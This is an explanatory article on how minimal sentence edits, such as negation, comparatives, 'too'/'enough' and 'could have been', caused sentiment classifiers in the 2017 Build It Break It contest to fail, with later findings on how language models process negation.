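# Minimal sentence pairs that make sentiment analysis systems fail

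## Sentiment classifiers and the 2017 Build It Break It contest

A sentiment classifier is a program that labels a text positive, negative or, in some cases, neutral. Film studios use these programs to gauge how audiences receive a release, and researchers have tested them on film reviews since 2002. *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (Gosai, De and colleagues, 2026) traces accuracy on the standard benchmarks from about 82% in the early years to 97–98% for recent large language models. It reports that sarcasm still causes errors, as do reviews from a platform or period that the training data did not cover.

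A benchmark score shows how many texts a classifier labels correctly, but little about which ones it gets wrong or why. A 2017 contest called Build It, Break It: The Language Edition was designed to find these errors. Some teams supplied classifiers. Others changed a word or two in sentences from film reviews, trying to get a classifier to label one version correctly and the other incorrectly.

The classifiers in the contest worked on single sentences, which are harder to classify than whole reviews. *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) pointed out that in a long review a program can rely on a few strong words such as "awesome" or "exhilarating". A sentence may contain only one such word, and a "not" in front of it can reverse the sentiment. Before that paper, accuracy on single sentences had not risen above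 80% for several years, even with only two labels.

### What an ordinary test score leaves out

Researchers usually test a classifier by splitting a large set of labelled sentences at random, training on one part and counting the correct answers on the other. In *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, their account of the contest they organised, Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017) objected that this method gives nobody a reason to care about constructions that are rare in the collection. Negation, their example, is infrequent enough that a system can ignore it during training with little penalty. Rare constructions also have little effect on test scores. If a construction occurs in one sentence out of a hundred, it would appear in about 18 sentences of a 1,821-sentence test set, the size Socher and colleagues used for the two-label task. A classifier that gets all 18 wrong loses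 one percentage point.

Socher and colleagues had already published figures that show the effect. On ordinary test sentences, a simple statistical classifier that counted single words and two-word sequences scored 83.1%, and their own much more complex network scored 85.4%. They then negated 21 positive sentences and checked whether each prediction flipped from positive to negative. The prediction flipped for 19.0% of the sentences with the counting classifier and 71.4% with the network. Although 21 sentences is a small sample, the gap between the two systems grew from about 2 percentage points to about 52.

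Rare linguistic patterns are harder to learn as well as harder to measure. *Changing the World by Changing the Data* (2021) cites an experiment with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. RoBERTa learned English irregular verb forms, which are very common, from under 10 million word-pieces of text. After 30 billion word-pieces, it still struggled with "island effects", the restrictions on which part of a sentence a question can be about.

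Random splitting can also hide a classifier's reliance on surface cues, which are words or phrases that often go with one label and that a program can use without working out what the sentence means. Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, gave an example from a different task, deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. The people who wrote the examples often produced a contradiction by inserting "not", so classifiers learned to answer "contradiction" whenever they met the word. The rule does not hold in general, since "the man is awake" does not contradict "the man is not sleeping". But a random split puts the writers' habit into both the training part and the test part, so the bad rule scores well. Sentiment data contain surface cues too. Li, Cohn and Baldwin (2017), in *BIBI System Description*, suspected one of their own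 classifiers of treating "the performance is" as a sign of praise because the phrase appeared more often in favourable training sentences than in unfavourable ones.

An ordinary test set, sampled from natural text, reflects how often different phenomena occur, and *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) grants that it is still useful for judging performance in the average case. The survey also describes an alternative, the challenge set, which is written to test specific phenomena. Researchers had used challenge sets for decades, especially in machine translation. Ettinger and colleagues saw a practical need for them too, because users will try to break any released system for fun.

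### How the contest ran

According to the contest's official page, *Build It, Break It*, the idea came from a panel discussion at a 2016 workshop. The moderator, Chris Dyer, asserted that he could construct a failing example for any linguistically naive model, and most of the panel agreed, rather flippantly by the page's account. The organisers borrowed the format from Build It, Break It, Fix It, a computer security contest that the University of Maryland's cybersecurity centre launched in 2014, according to the UMIACS news item *Daumé Co-Organizes Natural Language Processing Contest*. The language edition also had a question-answering task, but no outside team built a system for it, and the published results concern sentiment.

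The contest had three phases. In the first, teams called builders made classifiers, using the supplied training data if they wished, and submitted predictions for 500 new sentences. In the second, the breakers saw those predictions and wrote their pairs, with one week scheduled for the work. Builders did not have to submit code, so breakers mostly had to guess how a classifier would respond to a given edit. The University of Melbourne team was better placed because it had entered two of the classifiers itself. In the third phase, the organisers shuffled all the sentences together and sent them to the builders, who ran their systems unchanged and returned the labels.

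The training data came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which Socher and colleagues built from sentences on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. A parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, divided each sentence into phrases. Three people rated every phrase, including the full sentence, on a slider from very negative to very positive. The organisers put these ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, called sentences below 0.4 negative and those above 0.6 positive, and threw out the neutral ones. That left 6,921 sentences, with 166,738 rated phrases as an optional extra. *Strawman* (Cho, 2017) counts one fewer of each. Every sentence in the contest was therefore either positive or negative, but a few of the classifiers still answered "neutral" and lost the point each time.

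Breakers received a further set of review sentences, 500 according to the organisers and 521 according to two breaker teams. Each pair had to consist of a sentence from this set, copied word for word, and an edited version of it. This rule kept the test sentences close to the kind of text the classifiers had been trained on, to give the classifiers a reasonable chance. The breakers also decided the gold labels, the answers that count as correct, for both sentences in their own pairs. Ettinger and colleagues later found some of these labels questionable.

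### The six classifiers

Teams entered three of the classifiers, and the organisers added three more. The systems differ most in how much word order or grammar they can represent, which matters when the test consists of small edits.

Strawman was Cho's attempt at "the most naive and straightforward baseline". It turns every word and every pair of adjacent words into a list of numbers, averages the lists, and feeds the average to a small neural network. It combines the answers of five such networks, which differ only in their random starting points. Averaging discards position, so Strawman retains word order only within each pair. It has a list of numbers for "not good" but none for the longer phrase "not a very good". Cho predicted that it would fail on any expression of more than two words whose meaning is not the sum of its parts.

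One of the organisers built the simplest system, a linear bag-of-n-grams model. It gives a weight to each n-gram, in this case a run of one to three adjacent words, and adds up the weights. Here too, word order matters only within a run.

Li and colleagues at Melbourne entered two convolutional networks of identical design, one trained on the rated phrases and the other on whole sentences only. Each network slides pattern detectors along the sentence, over windows of three, four and five words, and keeps only the strongest response of each detector. It can represent word order within a window, but not where in the sentence the match occurred.

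Kalchbrenner, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2014), at the University of Oxford, presented the Dynamic Convolutional Neural Network (DCNN) in *A Convolutional Neural Network for Modelling Sentences*. They changed the step that discards position so that the network keeps several of the strongest responses for each detector, in their original order. The network then runs further detectors over these responses, so it can relate distant phrases and represent which came first. It uses no grammatical analysis.

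RNTN, the Recursive Neural Tensor Network of Socher and colleagues, is the only one of the six classifiers that works from an explicit grammatical analysis. A parser first arranges the sentence as a tree in which every phrase has two parts. The network then combines the parts from the bottom up, using the same learned function each time. For "not very good", it merges "very" with "good", then merges "not" with the result. It assigns a sentiment label to each merged phrase, and the label at the top of the tree is its prediction for the whole sentence.

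Li and colleagues expected DCNN and RNTN to best handle edits that rearrange a sentence or reverse a comparison, but reported that the two models did not.

### Minimal pairs and breaks

Linguists have long used minimal pairs, two sentences that differ only in the point under study. The method suits rare constructions. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023) notes that a sample of natural text is likely to contain few sentences where a given construction matters, whereas a minimal pair can isolate it directly. The contest used the term more loosely, to mean an original sentence and a very small edit of it. To judge whether an edit was small enough, the organisers suggested that breakers ask whether they would know what to conclude about a system that handled one sentence but not the other.

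The organisers' example changes "I love this movie!" to "I'm mad for this movie!" Both sentences are positive, but a crude classifier might label the second negative because of the word "mad". A classifier can be right or wrong on each sentence, so there are four possible outcomes.

| Label for "I love this movie!" | Label for "I'm mad for this movie!" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| positive (correct) | positive (correct) | no break |
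| positive (correct) | negative (wrong) | break |
| negative (wrong) | positive (correct) | break |
| negative (wrong) | negative (wrong) | no break |

A pair breaks a system when the system labels exactly one of the two sentences correctly, no matter which one. The last row is the awkward case, because a system that gets both sentences wrong counts as unbroken, just like one that gets both right. The organisers chose this rule to help diagnose errors. If a system gets one version right and the other wrong, the edit is the likely cause. They ranked builders partly by break rate, the share of pairs that broke a system.

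"I love this movie!" and its edited version form a label-preserving pair because the correct label is the same for both. In a label-changing pair, the edit reverses the correct label. The contest page's example is "Every actor in this movie is horrible" and "Every actor in this movie is wonderful", with a warning that even a stupid system would probably get both right.

A classifier with only two labels breaks on a label-preserving pair when it changes its answer, and on a label-changing pair when it doesn't. A program that called every sentence positive would therefore break on every label-changing pair but never on a label-preserving one. The mix of pairs in a test can greatly affect how often a classifier breaks, and at least one team's mix was lopsided, since only 12 of the 99 pairs from Ohio State University were label-preserving.

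### The breakers and their edits

The four teams that submitted pairs came from Ohio State, Utrecht University, the University of Melbourne and VTeX, a company in Vilnius. Melbourne and VTeX generated their edits by machine and then selected or corrected them manually, while the other two teams wrote theirs by hand.

Mahler, Cheung and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking NLP*, the Ohio State team's paper, sorted the edits into four kinds:

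- Morphological and syntactic edits change the form of a word or the structure of the sentence, for instance by adding a negation or altering a comparative.
- Semantic edits change the truth conditions of the sentence, that is, what would have to be the case for it to be true, by means other than word form and structure.
- Pragmatic edits depend on inferences beyond the literal meaning, which a reader draws from general principles of how people communicate.
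- World-knowledge edits make the sentiment depend on facts from outside language, such as what a certain actor's films are like.

Mahler and colleagues acknowledged that the categories aren't sharply separated. Nearly every edit in the collection changes literal meaning somehow, so in practice "semantic" covers the edits that don't rely on word form or grammar. World knowledge could arguably count as part of pragmatics, but they kept it separate because a reader with perfect English who knew nothing about films would still miss the point of the sentences that depend on it.

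The Utrecht team tested many of the same kinds of edits, but without a fixed scheme. In *Breaking Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews*, Staliūnaitė and Bonfil (2017) describe using modal verbs such as "could", adverbs that carry a judgement ("hardly", "supposedly"), famous names, rearranged syntax, and questions or punctuation that hint at doubt. They labelled each sentence by asking themselves "Would I watch this movie based on the comment?" and whether the sentence was likely to accompany a five-star rating. They warned that others might not always agree with their answers.

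## Changes to word form and sentence structure

Mahler and colleagues classed edits to negation and to comparatives (such as "harder than" and "less than") as morphological and syntactic because both are subject to co-occurrence restrictions, the rules on which expressions must or can appear together. "Not" requires a verb phrase such as "quite brought it off", but the verb phrase doesn't require "not", so a breaker can delete the negation and keep a grammatical sentence. A comparative requires two things to compare. The ending "-er" also has to attach to a word such as "hard", whereas "less" can stand alone, as in "laugh less" (not "laugh lesser").

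The criterion fits negation better than it fits comparatives. Mahler and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "less" and "more" differ only in the direction of the ranking, which is a difference of meaning as much as of grammar.

The scope of a word like "not" is the part of the sentence it applies to. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) gives the example "I do not call customer service often", where the scope of "not" is "call customer service often". The speaker denies only calling often, and may well call sometimes. To interpret a negated sentence, a classifier has to find the negation and work out its scope. Mahler and colleagues expected the contest's classifiers to do reasonably well on the original sentences, but expected a system with no model of scope to miss the change in sentiment when an edit touched only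 the negation or the comparative.

### Five pairs

Mahler and colleagues published four pairs from this category, picked because most or all of the six classifiers mislabelled the edited sentence.

| Original | Edited version | Correct label | Systems wrong on the edited version |
|---|---|---|---|
| "has not quite brought it off" | "has quite brought it off" | negative to positive | 4 of 6 |
| "laugh harder than any movie" | "laugh less than any movie" | positive to negative | 6 of 6 |
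| "great big ball of entertainment" | "great big ball of anti-entertainment" | positive to negative | 4 of 6 |
| "remarkably convincing" | "remarkably unconvincing" | positive to negative | 4 of 6 |

The "not quite" sentence is about a screenwriter, Ross, who has taken a risk with the structure of a screenplay. To a program that counts single words, the edited version differs only in lacking "not", and few of the remaining words look favourable. To "bring off" a risk is to succeed at it, but neither "brought" nor "off" is a word of praise. The four systems that erred did so on the version without "not", so they can't have failed by ignoring a negation and more likely missed the idiom.

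The edited sentence is also slightly odd English. Mahler and colleagues concede that many speakers find "has quite brought it off" archaic or pretentious, and that a speaker would stress "quite", which the written text doesn't show. They defend the sentence by citing British usage that some of them had heard. "Not quite" is a common expression, and speakers disagree about it far less. The pair therefore changes both the negation and how natural the phrase sounds.

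The comparative pair is about the film *School of Rock*. For a word-counting program, "less" replaces "harder", but "laugh", usually a good sign in a review, remains. To label the edited sentence correctly, a classifier has to combine "less" with "laugh" and then with "than any movie I've seen this year", which makes this the reviewer's least funny film of the year. All six systems failed, including the Recursive Neural Tensor Network, which builds a grammatical tree. The label also depends on the film being a comedy, since getting the fewest laughs is no criticism of a tragedy. The pair therefore requires some of the same knowledge as edits that change a film's genre, which Mahler and colleagues classed as semantic.

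"Anti-entertainment" is a poor test of negation. If a classifier treats it as one word, that word was probably missing from its training data, so the classifier must judge the phrase by the remaining words, including "great". If the classifier splits it at the hyphen, it still finds "entertainment". Both cases lead to a "positive" label, but the error in the first comes only from a gap in vocabulary. Li and colleagues described systems built on short runs of words as very sensitive to unknown words, but thought that better word representations or spelling normalisation could solve the problem.

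"Unconvincing" is a fairer choice because reviewers commonly use it. But a classifier can learn it as a separate word with its own unfavourable weight, without connecting it to "convincing", and so answer correctly without interpreting "un-". A classifier that can interpret "un-" could also answer wrongly, because the rest of the sentence contains "remarkably", "heroism" and "seductive allure", which could outweigh one unfavourable word.

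Staliūnaitė and Bonfil wrote a pair that keeps most of the words but rearranges them. "Someone has to save us from Lawrence's onslaught of cinematic dross" becomes "Lawrence is someone who has saved us from an onslaught of cinematic dross." Lawrence goes from making the bad films to rescuing us from them. A word-counting program finds "onslaught", "dross" and a form of "save" in both sentences, so it has almost no basis for rating them differently. It would have to identify who does the saving, which depends on the grammar of the whole clause.

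Besides rearranging the sentence, the edit changes "has to save" to "has saved". A rescue that was only needed has now happened, and a classifier might react to that alone. Staliūnaitė and Bonfil gave no error count for this pair, so it only illustrates a difficulty.

One of the Ohio State team's pairs that broke no system also involved "not". The team changed "This is one of the worst movies of the year" to "This is not one of the worst movies of the year" and labelled both versions negative. A program that ignored "not" would get both sentences right, and Mahler and colleagues suspected that the classifiers may simply have detected "worst".

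### Negation and comparatives in the Melbourne error analysis

Li and colleagues looked at which edits had fooled their own convolutional networks and found the networks relatively robust when a breaker added or removed "not", or added the prefix "un-". They attributed this to the short word patterns that the networks learn. If "not" stands next to the word it reverses, a pattern detector can treat "not good" as a single unfavourable unit, without a general method for working out which words "not" affects. Li and colleagues thought the same explanation applied to the simple model that adds up weights for runs of one to three words.

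That is hard to reconcile with the negation experiment by Socher and colleagues, in which a word-counting classifier seldom changed its answer. Their classifier counted runs of at most two words, and counting longer runs may explain some of the difference. The evidence also differs, since Socher and colleagues counted answers on a small set of sentences, whereas Li and colleagues gave an overall judgement of their errors, without figures for each type of edit.

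The networks, however, tended to miss changes from "more than" to "less than" and from "is" to "was". Li and colleagues attributed such errors to complex grammar and to dependencies between distant words, although the two classifiers that should have handled these better did not. Distance can't be the whole explanation, because "less than" fits inside a three-word window. While "not" usually reverses the word or phrase beside it, the effect of "less" depends on both the quality being compared and the standard of comparison, which a classifier has to use together.

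The four Ohio State pairs are consistent with this pattern, since the comparative made all six systems fail and the other edits made four fail each. But four pairs chosen because they caused failures are weak evidence for any ranking.

Researchers have also used comparatives to test inference outside sentiment analysis. One such test assumed that if X is more Y than Z, then Z is less Y than X. It counted a model as deficient if the model couldn't infer "Bob is less cheerful than Anne" from "Anne is more cheerful than Bob". *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) objects that the rule doesn't hold for every choice of words. For example, "Anne is more cheerful than careful" doesn't imply that "careful" is less cheerful than Anne. Generating large numbers of sentiment pairs by swapping "more" and "less" calls for similar caution, since calling a film "less violent than" its predecessor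 could be praise or a complaint.

### Negating prefixes in language models

A word is rarely wholly unknown to a modern language model, because the model splits text into tokens, which can be whole words or fragments. These splits don't always keep prefixes intact. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2024) traced how several models split "anticlinal". The first token was "anti" for the 2018 model BERT, "antic" for GPT-4 and "ant" for LLaMA-2. Of 2,089 words with negating prefixes or suffixes, the best tokeniser kept the negating part intact in only about 75%.

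These bad splits did less harm than one might expect. Truong and colleagues asked three models whether a given word contained a negation, after showing them two worked examples. GPT-4 recognized the negation in 89.0% of the words that contained one, and LLaMA-2 in 76.7%. Adding a hyphen, as in "un-intended", raised the figures to 91.6% and 95.6%. This suggests that the hyphen in "anti-entertainment" would help a language model.

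The models did worse on invented words such as "dis-roagly". GPT-4 recognised the negation in only 43.4% of them. Most of the errors involved prefixes such as "a-" and "re-", which negate some words but not others. With familiar words, therefore, the models seem to have drawn on knowledge of the whole word as well as its prefix.

Truong and colleagues also tested sentiment directly, using film-review sentences, some from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. In one of the two collections, accuracy was about as high on sentences with negating prefixes or suffixes as on other sentences, and in the other it was higher. When they replaced words like "uninteresting" with "not interesting", accuracy fell slightly, so the prefix was, if anything, a stronger cue than "not".

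A negating prefix was a cue towards "negative" for the models. They did better on unfavourable sentences containing words with such prefixes than on favourable ones, and this bias could cause errors with a word like "incredible", which is usually favourable despite its prefix. Truong and colleagues cautioned that review sentences tend to contain many signs of sentiment, which makes the effect of one prefix hard to isolate. The models they tested are also several generations old.

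The 2026 tests of prefixes use tasks other than sentiment analysis. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) used questions about passages that contain a negation. Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model, answered 56.4% correctly when the negation was a prefix or suffix and 60.5% when it was a single word such as "not". Tan and Blanco then gave several models extra training in predicting whether the next sentence of a text would contain a negation, with separate copies trained on different kinds of negation. Training on prefixes and suffixes helped most on this test. It raised the accuracy of RoBERTa, a 2019 model, from 54.1% to 68.0%, compared with 65.2% after training on single-word negations. For Llama 3.2-3B, the gain was under one percentage point and not statistically significant.

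In a different setting, logical inference, models handled negative prefixes much better than "not". Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models whether one statement followed from another, such as whether "someone must be at a party" implies that the person will probably be there. Some questions began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", while matching ones began "Is it not correct that" or "Is it not valid to conclude that". The models averaged 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with "not". Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5% with the prefix and 17.5% with "not", and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 78.1% and 20.8%.

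Scores so far below the 50% expected from guessing suggest that the models interpreted the question differently from the researchers. Hasan and colleagues point out that "Is it not correct that...?" can be a rhetorical question that invites agreement. Sonnet's rate of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5% with that wording. Many people would read it the same way, so the gap may have more to do with ambiguity than with a failure to process "not". The researchers also disabled or minimized step-by-step reasoning where they could.

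### Models that register "not" and still give the wrong answer

The strongest evidence that recent models mishandle "not" comes from factual questions. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, 2026) inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six existing test sets covering facts, logical reasoning and images. They counted only cases where a model had answered the original question correctly. A model fails if, for example, it answers "Madrid" to both "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?"

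Across eight models, the average rate of repeated answers ranged from 37% to 71%. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer in 52.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 39.7%. Models repeated their answers more often when they had been more confident in the original. One reason for caution is that people rarely ask what isn't the capital of Spain, so a model may treat the "not" as a mistake. Yoon and colleagues checked that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but such questions can still be unusual.

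A wrong answer doesn't mean that the negation had no effect inside the model. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, separated the two with 648 pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and the same sentence without "not". For each pair they had two candidate endings, one right for the plain version and one right for the negated version. They then measured two things:

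- Accuracy is the share of sentences for which the model gives the right ending a higher probability than the wrong one.
- Sensitivity is the share of pairs for which adding "not" shifts the model's preference towards the ending that fits the negated sentence, whether or not the shift is large enough to change the answer.

Six open models scored 92–97% for accuracy on the plain sentences but only 45–58% on the negated ones, even though their sensitivity was 95–98%. If a model strongly prefers "frog" to "mammal" as the end of the plain sentence, adding "not" may weaken that preference without reversing it, so the model responds to the negation but still gives the wrong answer.

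Zhou and colleagues traced much of the problem to attention, the part of a language model that carries information from one word's position to another. In the later stages of processing, some attention components made words commonly associated with the topic more likely, whether or not the sentence was negated. When the researchers stopped the later components from bringing in information from earlier words, accuracy on negated sentences rose from 50.5% to 67.8% for Llama-3.1 and from 45.2% to 65.9% for Mistral. This suggests that those components were contributing to the errors rather than merely failing to help. Many errors remained, and the experiment covered only explicit markers such as "not", leaving out words like "unhappy" and "seldom".

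*How Language Models Compute Negation*, a separate study of Gemma-3 and Qwen3, also found that negation enters the computation well before the final step and later pushes the model away from the original answer. *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem* (2025), which tested inference in several languages, reports that larger models may handle negation better.

Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) found in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* that six open models preserved negation almost perfectly when translating between languages. The researchers averaged the difference in the models' internal activity between negated sentences and their plain counterparts. Adding this difference to a model's activity usually produced a negated translation of a plain sentence, and subtracting it usually removed a negation. Subtracting it also reversed the meaning in 68.2% of the 44 cases where a model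 had translated a Chinese negation with an antonym or a negative prefix, as in "unwilling". The models' internal signal for negation therefore isn't limited to the word "not".

Sentiment classification probably falls between these tasks. To answer a negated factual question, a model must give something other than the answer it has learned. A translation system only has to reproduce the negation. A sentiment classifier has no stored answer to override when it processes a new review, but it must work out how the negation changes the reviewer's verdict, and a strongly favourable word could mislead it much as "Madrid" does. Failure rates on factual questions therefore can't be used as estimates of failure rates on reviews.

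Recent sentiment results provide less evidence about negation. *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (2025) tested models on texts altered to reverse their sentiment, and mid-sized and open models did much worse on the altered texts. But most of the alterations changed emotional words, tone or emoji, and relatively few involved negation, so the drop can't be attributed to negation.

Yanaka and Yamamoto used sentences from product and service reviews, but asked models for the scope of the negation instead of the sentiment. Given ten worked examples, the small open model Qwen3-4B got 76.0% right when it had to copy out the words in the scope, and 69.8% when it had to put brackets around them. Accuracy fell to 32.6% when it had to give only the last word of the scope, and to zero when it had to mark each word of the sentence with a 0 or a 1. The negations were the same in every format, so a low score on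 such a test can reflect the answer format as much as difficulty with negation.

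## Changes to words and operators that alter literal meaning

Mahler and colleagues reserved the semantic category for edits that work through meaning alone. They acknowledged that their other edits also change meaning, but those edits exploit something else as well, such as the position of "not".

Most of their semantic edits introduce or change an operator, a word that acts on the meaning of the phrase it applies to, such as "too", "enough" or "only". The distinction is weakest for these words because they have their own grammatical rules. "Too" comes before an adjective, "enough" comes after it, and both can introduce a clause that other degree words can't: a film can be "too dumb to make the grade" but not "very dumb to make the grade". The co-occurrence test that classed comparatives as grammatical would class "too" and "enough" the same way. The contest overview by Ettinger and colleagues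 lists "Comparative" as the rationale for one of the Ohio State team's "too"/"enough" pairs.

### Polarity shifters and sentiment composition

"Too", "hardly" and "not" are polarity shifters, words that change the sentiment of what they apply to. In *Contextual Valence Shifters*, Polanyi and Zaenen proposed accounting for them to correct programs that just count favourable and unfavourable words. In their method, each word starts with a score, which rules adjust according to the context.

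| Type of shifter | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | "clever" becomes "not clever" | +2 becomes −2 |
| Intensifier | "suspicious" becomes "deeply suspicious" | −2 becomes −3 |
| Weakening adverb | "efficient" becomes "rather efficient" | +2 becomes +1 |
| Modal verb | "This film should be brilliant" | "brilliant" counts as 0 |
| Word that implies an expectation | "sufficient" becomes "barely sufficient" | positive becomes negative |
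| Reported speech | "John said that Mary was a slob" | the insult counts as John's view, not the writer's |

They applied the rules to a short, partly invented review that contains eleven favourable words and one unfavourable word, "failure". "Brilliant" scores zero because the reviewer says only that the film *should* be brilliant. The words describing Sylvester Stallone's "happy, wonderful" character and his "sweet" wife score zero because they concern the story, not the film's quality. The reviewer says the plot "sounds" great, but the "however" that follows turns "great" into −1, and "failure" adds another −1. The total is −2, whereas a simple count would have made the review strongly positive.

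*Towards Bootstrapping a Polarity Shifter Lexicon* (Schulder, Wiegand and colleagues, 2017) uses "polarity shifter" narrowly, for content words that act like negation. For example, "Peter failed to pass the exam" means the same as "Peter did not pass the exam". Nouns such as "downfall" and adjectives such as "devoid" can have a similar effect.

A sentence can contain several shifters, so the order in which a program applies them matters. Moilanen and Pulman (2007), in *Sentiment composition*, proposed that sentiment builds up along the grammar of a sentence, much as meaning does. As Moilanen and Pulman (2009), in *Multi-entity Sentiment Scoring*, describe the model, it joins two parts of a sentence at a time and works out the sentiment of the result before moving on. It has three main operations:

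- Propagation: a part with sentiment passes it to a neutral part, so "funny things" is positive.
- Reversal: certain words flip the sentiment of their partner, so "no talent" is negative and "tax decreases" is positive.
- Conflict resolution: when a positive part meets a negative one, the grammatical construction determines which prevails. "Helpline" decides the sentiment of "abuse helpline", but "useless" decides that of "useless helpline".

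In the headline "EU opposes credit crunch rescue package", "credit" is positive, "credit crunch" is negative, "credit crunch rescue" is positive again, and "opposes" makes the whole headline negative. The model used handwritten rules and a dictionary of 57,103 sentiment words, 1,700 of which could reverse another word's sentiment. The Recursive Neural Tensor Network in the 2017 contest also combined phrases from the bottom up, but learned how from people's ratings.

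Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, compared simple rules, such as reversing the sentiment of a negated word, with people's judgements. They showed people four words or phrases at a time, asked which was the most positive and which the most negative, and converted the answers into scores from −1 to 1 for 3,207 terms. Adding a negator to a positive word lowered its score by 0.926 on average. A drop of that size would take a word from 0.7 to about −0.23, whereas the reversal rule would put it at −0.7.

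Modals such as "could" and "might" lowered positive words by only 0.317 on average. Degree adverbs such as "very" and "fairly" shifted scores less, by 0.201 on average, and could raise or lower them. Words of the same type also differed, with "will not be" shifting scores by 0.41 more than "never". Kiritchenko and Mohammad concluded that learning from data was more promising than using fixed rules. All six contest classifiers learned from data, but that helps only if the training sentences contain enough examples of each shifter.

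### "Too" and "enough"

In one Ohio State pair, a review calls the film *Stealth* "just too dumb to make the grade", and the edited version calls it "just dumb enough to make the grade". "Too dumb" means that the film exceeds the acceptable level of dumbness and fails, while "dumb enough" means that it reaches the required level and succeeds. "Dumb" is unfavourable in both sentences, so a classifier has to detect whether the film makes the grade and give that more weight than the insult. Reversing the sentiment of "dumb" would not help, because "too dumb" doesn't mean clever.

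Five of the six classifiers mislabelled the edited sentence, which Mahler and colleagues had labelled positive. But the sentence isn't straightforward praise, because the grade is admission to the "Jerry Bruckheimer/Michael Bay school" of war films. Saying that a film is dumb enough to get in sounds like an insult to the school and possibly to the film. The edit also changes "just" from meaning "simply" to meaning something like "exactly" or "barely".

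Another pair broke all six systems. The original calls a film a "bizarre (and sometimes repulsive) exercise" that is "a little too willing to swoon in its own weird embrace". Replacing "a little too willing" with "just willing enough" changes the label from negative to positive. Unlike the *Stealth* pair, this one doesn't specify what the film would be too willing *for*, so a reader has to supply a standard, roughly how much self-indulgence suits such a film, and conclude that the original exceeds it and the edited version meets it.

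All six classifiers labelled both versions negative. Ettinger and colleagues concluded that none of them could infer the positive effect of "just ... enough" in a previously negative context, but added that they would want several pairs testing the same phenomenon to be more confident. However, "bizarre", "repulsive" and "weird" appear in both versions, so a classifier could label both negative without processing "too" or "enough". The edited sentence can also mean that the film is barely willing to swoon, so a negative label is not obviously wrong.

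### Reported praise, implied failure and opposites

A writer can also repeat praise without agreeing with it. The Ohio State team changed "An exceptional science fiction film" to "Many have told me this is an exceptional science fiction film", followed by "but I simply can't see why". Five of the six systems missed the change from positive to negative. To get it right, a classifier has to recognise that "exceptional" is other people's opinion and that "can't see why" rejects it. The first step is Polanyi and Zaenen's reported-speech rule, which would only remove the praise and leave the sentence neutral, so the negative label depends on the second.

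This edit is large for a minimal pair because it adds twelve words to a five-word fragment. It also introduces plain negation with the word "can't".

Adding "keep trying to" is a smaller change. In the original sentence, two actresses "offset these distractions" by having "so much apparent fun that it becomes contagious". In the edited version they "keep trying to offset" the distractions, and four of the six systems got it wrong. Readers are meant to infer that the actresses haven't succeeded, because people don't usually keep trying to do something they have already done.

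Linguists call that inference an implicature, which a reader draws from context and can later drop. Someone can say "she kept trying to fix it, and in the end she did" without contradicting herself. "She failed to fix it, and she did fix it" is a contradiction when it describes a single attempt, because "failed" entails, as part of its literal meaning, that she did not fix it. *Not wacky vs. definitely wacky* (2023) warns that language-processing research often confuses implicature with entailment. Staliūnaitė and Bonfil also used "try" to suggest failure in the Utrecht pairs, and described the effect as an implicature. By that analysis, the Ohio State edit is pragmatic, while "fail to offset" would have been a semantic edit.

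The negative label is also disputable, because the edited sentence still says that the actresses have so much fun that it becomes contagious. If the fun spreads to the audience, their attempts at least partly succeed.

The clearest semantic pair replaces a verb with its opposite. A reviewer complains that the makers of a film seem to have read Roger Ebert's glossary of film clichés and "took every cliche in there". The team changed "took" to "avoided", which made the sentence positive, and all six systems got it wrong. A reader can easily infer that avoiding clichés is good because clichés are bad. Moilanen and Pulman's reversal rule for this combination made "end the hostility" positive, and it would handle "avoided every cliche" if the dictionary listed "avoid" as a reversing verb.

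But opposites were not always so difficult. Mahler and colleagues found that eight of the 27 pairs that failed to break more than half of the systems involved changes to word meaning. This may be because many opposites carry sentiment themselves. Replacing "wonderful" with "horrible" gives a classifier an obvious cue, whereas "took" and "avoided" have a clear sentiment only when combined with "cliche".

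The Utrecht team reported the most errors for words that express a judgement but are neither positive nor negative themselves, including "too", "enough", "hardly", "barely" and "supposedly". One of its pairs changes "Munich is more measured and classy than Spielberg's action-adventures" to "hardly more measured and classy". Most systems labelled the original positive, but only about half labelled the edited version negative. A reader has to see that the difference between the films is small and that this disappoints the reviewer. In Polanyi and Zaenen's scheme, "barely sufficient" similarly suggests that the speaker had expected better.

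Staliūnaitė and Bonfil argued that replacing "hardly" with "a little" would remove the speaker's judgement but leave the truth conditions unchanged. If so, "hardly" isn't a semantic shifter by the Ohio State definition, even though it changes the sentiment. The comparison with Steven Spielberg's other films also makes less sense to a reader who doesn't know that he directed *Munich*.

### "Could have been" and "should have been"

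Both teams treated "could have been" as negative. The Utrecht team changed "Pride and Prejudice is a gorgeous and well-acted adaptation" to "could have been a gorgeous and well-acted adaptation". The new wording suggests that it wasn't, since a reviewer who thought it was would have said so. Almost all the systems labelled the original sentence correctly but missed the implication of the changed one.

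The Ohio State team labelled "This quirky, snarky contemporary fairy tale could have been a family blockbuster" negative. It then changed "could" to "should" and labelled the new sentence positive, but five of the six systems did not.

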